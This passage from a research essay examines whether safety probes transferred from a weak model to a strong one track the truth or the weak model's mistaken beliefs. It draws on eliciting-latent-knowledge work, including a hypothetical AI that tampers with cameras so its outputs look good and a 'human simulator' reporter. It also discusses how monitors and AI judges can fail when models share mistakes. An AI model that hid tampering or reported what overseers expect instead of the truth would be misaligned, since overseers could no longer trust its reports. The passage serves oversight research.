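The objection is strongest where safety researchers most want transfer to work. If people can label only easy texts, native and transferred probes start from the same labels, but the transferred probe also depends on a second model and a map between the two models. In the computer program example, both probes missed dangers that only the strong model could represent, so transfer offered no protection against them. If experts can label a few dozen hard texts, a native probe trained on those labels may match the transferred one.

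Transfer adds something when the weak model supplies information that the labelled texts do not. The weak model can score any number of hard texts, including unlabelled ones. A native probe would learn from correct labels on easy texts and have to extrapolate to hard ones, while a distilled probe would learn from error-prone labels on the hard texts. Burns and colleagues consider it unclear which of these problems better represents how future models will be supervised. The weak model's scores are useful only if the weak model generalises beyond the texts that people labelled and the strong model does not reproduce its mistakes.

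A direction may also come from tools that exist only for the small model, as the steering vector in *VERS* did. Researchers might also study a small model closely enough to establish by intervention which direction controls a behaviour, a result that no set of labelled texts would contain. They would have to repeat the intervention on the strong model, because it might use the direction differently.

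Some labels describe a model's own behaviour, such as whether it is lying. Transfer can also avoid relabelling this behaviour for the stronger model if both models share some internal sign of it.

### Truth, or what the weak model believes

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras will show and searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the predicted images look fine when something has gone badly wrong. The prediction model may contain information that the cameras are compromised, and the problem is how to extract it.

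*a bite sized introduction to elk* illustrates the obvious approach with a vault that protects a diamond. Engineers train a second system, the reporter, to read the internal state of the first, the predictor, and say whether the diamond is safe. They can label only situations in which a person can confirm the answer. These labels would fit both a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's internal state represents, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two disagree only when the images are misleading, and those situations have no labels.

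*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Probe transfer replaces the human with a weak model and fits the map explicitly. The question is then whether the transferred probe tracks the truth or whatever the weak model's probe scores as true.

A ridge map is trained to reproduce the weak probe's judgments. Here, t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and b is +1 if the weak probe accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. The table shows the probe that ridge regression with a very small penalty would learn from the scores b. A positive score in the last column means the transferred probe corrects the weak model's mistake.

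| Strong model's state | Weak probe's accuracy on the anchors | Weights learned | Score for a true answer that the weak probe rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t) | 80% | (0.6) | 0.6 |
| (t, b) | 100% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (t, 2b) | 100% | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| (t, b) | 80% | (0, 1) | −1 |

In the first row, the strong model represents the truth but not the weak model's belief. The weak model's errors therefore act as random noise and average out, so the transferred probe is right even where the weak one is wrong. In the second and third rows, every anchor is easy, so truth and belief coincide and the scores fit both equally well. The probe more closely follows whichever the strong model represents with larger activations. In the last row, some anchors are hard, and training on them makes the probe follow the weak model's belief exactly.

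Adding hard texts to the anchors helps a map cover them, but it can also turn a probe whose direction was undetermined into one that reliably repeats the weak model's mistakes. Correct labels on easy texts would leave a native probe's direction undetermined too. But if people could label even some of the texts that the weak model gets wrong, training on those labels would move a native probe towards t. The labels would do the same for the transferred probe only if researchers used them to retrain it.

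It is uncertain how clearly strong models represent the beliefs of weaker ones. A small language model's mistakes may be idiosyncratic, and the student models that Burns and colleagues studied had difficulty imitating them. Strong models are more likely to represent common human misconceptions clearly. A weak model trained on human text may share these misconceptions, in which case the strong model could predict the weak model's errors by representing what people commonly believe.

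The Alignment Research Center's work also shows how hard it is to rule out a human simulator without further labels. *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A human simulator could satisfy this criterion by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations consistent with the images. A linear probe is too simple to do this, but it can still read a belief that the strong model already represents.

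*Prizes for ELK proposals* traces the center's counterexamples to a mismatch between the predictor's model of the world and the human's. If a strong and a weak model differed in this way, the strong model would have no single direction matching the weak model's concept.

### Testing the two apart

One advantage of a weak model over a human supervisor is that researchers can measure its belief about any text by running the probe. If they know the right answers, they can then find the texts on which the model is wrong. They could take two-option questions with known answers, group them by which model gets them wrong, and score the transferred probe on each group separately.

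A probe could follow the truth, the weak model's belief, or the strong model's choice. A probe that follows either model fails on questions that model gets wrong, so only a probe that follows the truth succeeds when both models are wrong. An overall AUROC hides these differences because both models are right on most questions, and all three kinds of probe succeed on those.

Neither Bakker and Louizos nor Alpman and Altun report the accuracy of transferred probes on these groups. Mallen and colleagues' *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies the question within single models fine-tuned to answer wrongly in certain contexts. This setup distinguishes the truth from the model's output, but not from what a separate, weaker model believes.

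In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students on labels from weaker supervisors, using three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, and 15 language tasks. They also fine-tuned a comparison copy of each student on correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the comparison copy got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% correctly, so they gave the correct answer more often than they repeated the supervisor's mistake.

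The students also learned things from their supervisors that the comparison models had not learned from correct labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the comparison model got wrong, the students answered 42.2% correctly. These results make it plausible that a transferred probe would also correct some of the weak model's errors. They don't establish this, because fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states, while a probe has to use them as they are.

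### When both models make the same mistakes

Averaging over many labels removes errors that have no pattern the strong model can detect. Errors that both models make for the same reason probably do have such a pattern, so it matters how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of how similar two models are, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. If the actual total is 91%, it is halfway between the 82% expected by chance and 100%, since (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this kind of measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

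Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from a weak supervisor when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. The second figure is a better estimate of similarity's own contribution, though neither shows that making a supervisor's errors less similar to the student's would cause a larger gain. Still, we would expect this pattern if students can correct a supervisor's mistakes more easily when they don't share them.

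Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and, within each group, measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions alone did not explain this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

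Averaging probes from several source models may not cancel their errors, since the better sources may also be the ones that tend to make the same errors. This evidence applies less directly to a weak model and a much stronger one, because the comparison was between models of similar ability. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may be different among current ones.

Shared mistakes can also distort the tests of a transferred probe. Bakker and Louizos took their safety labels from another language model, Llama Guard 3, and researchers will be tempted to do the same for material that people cannot judge. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. Even after controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. If the model that labels the test set makes the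 same mistakes as the weak source model, the test will count the errors the probe inherited as correct.
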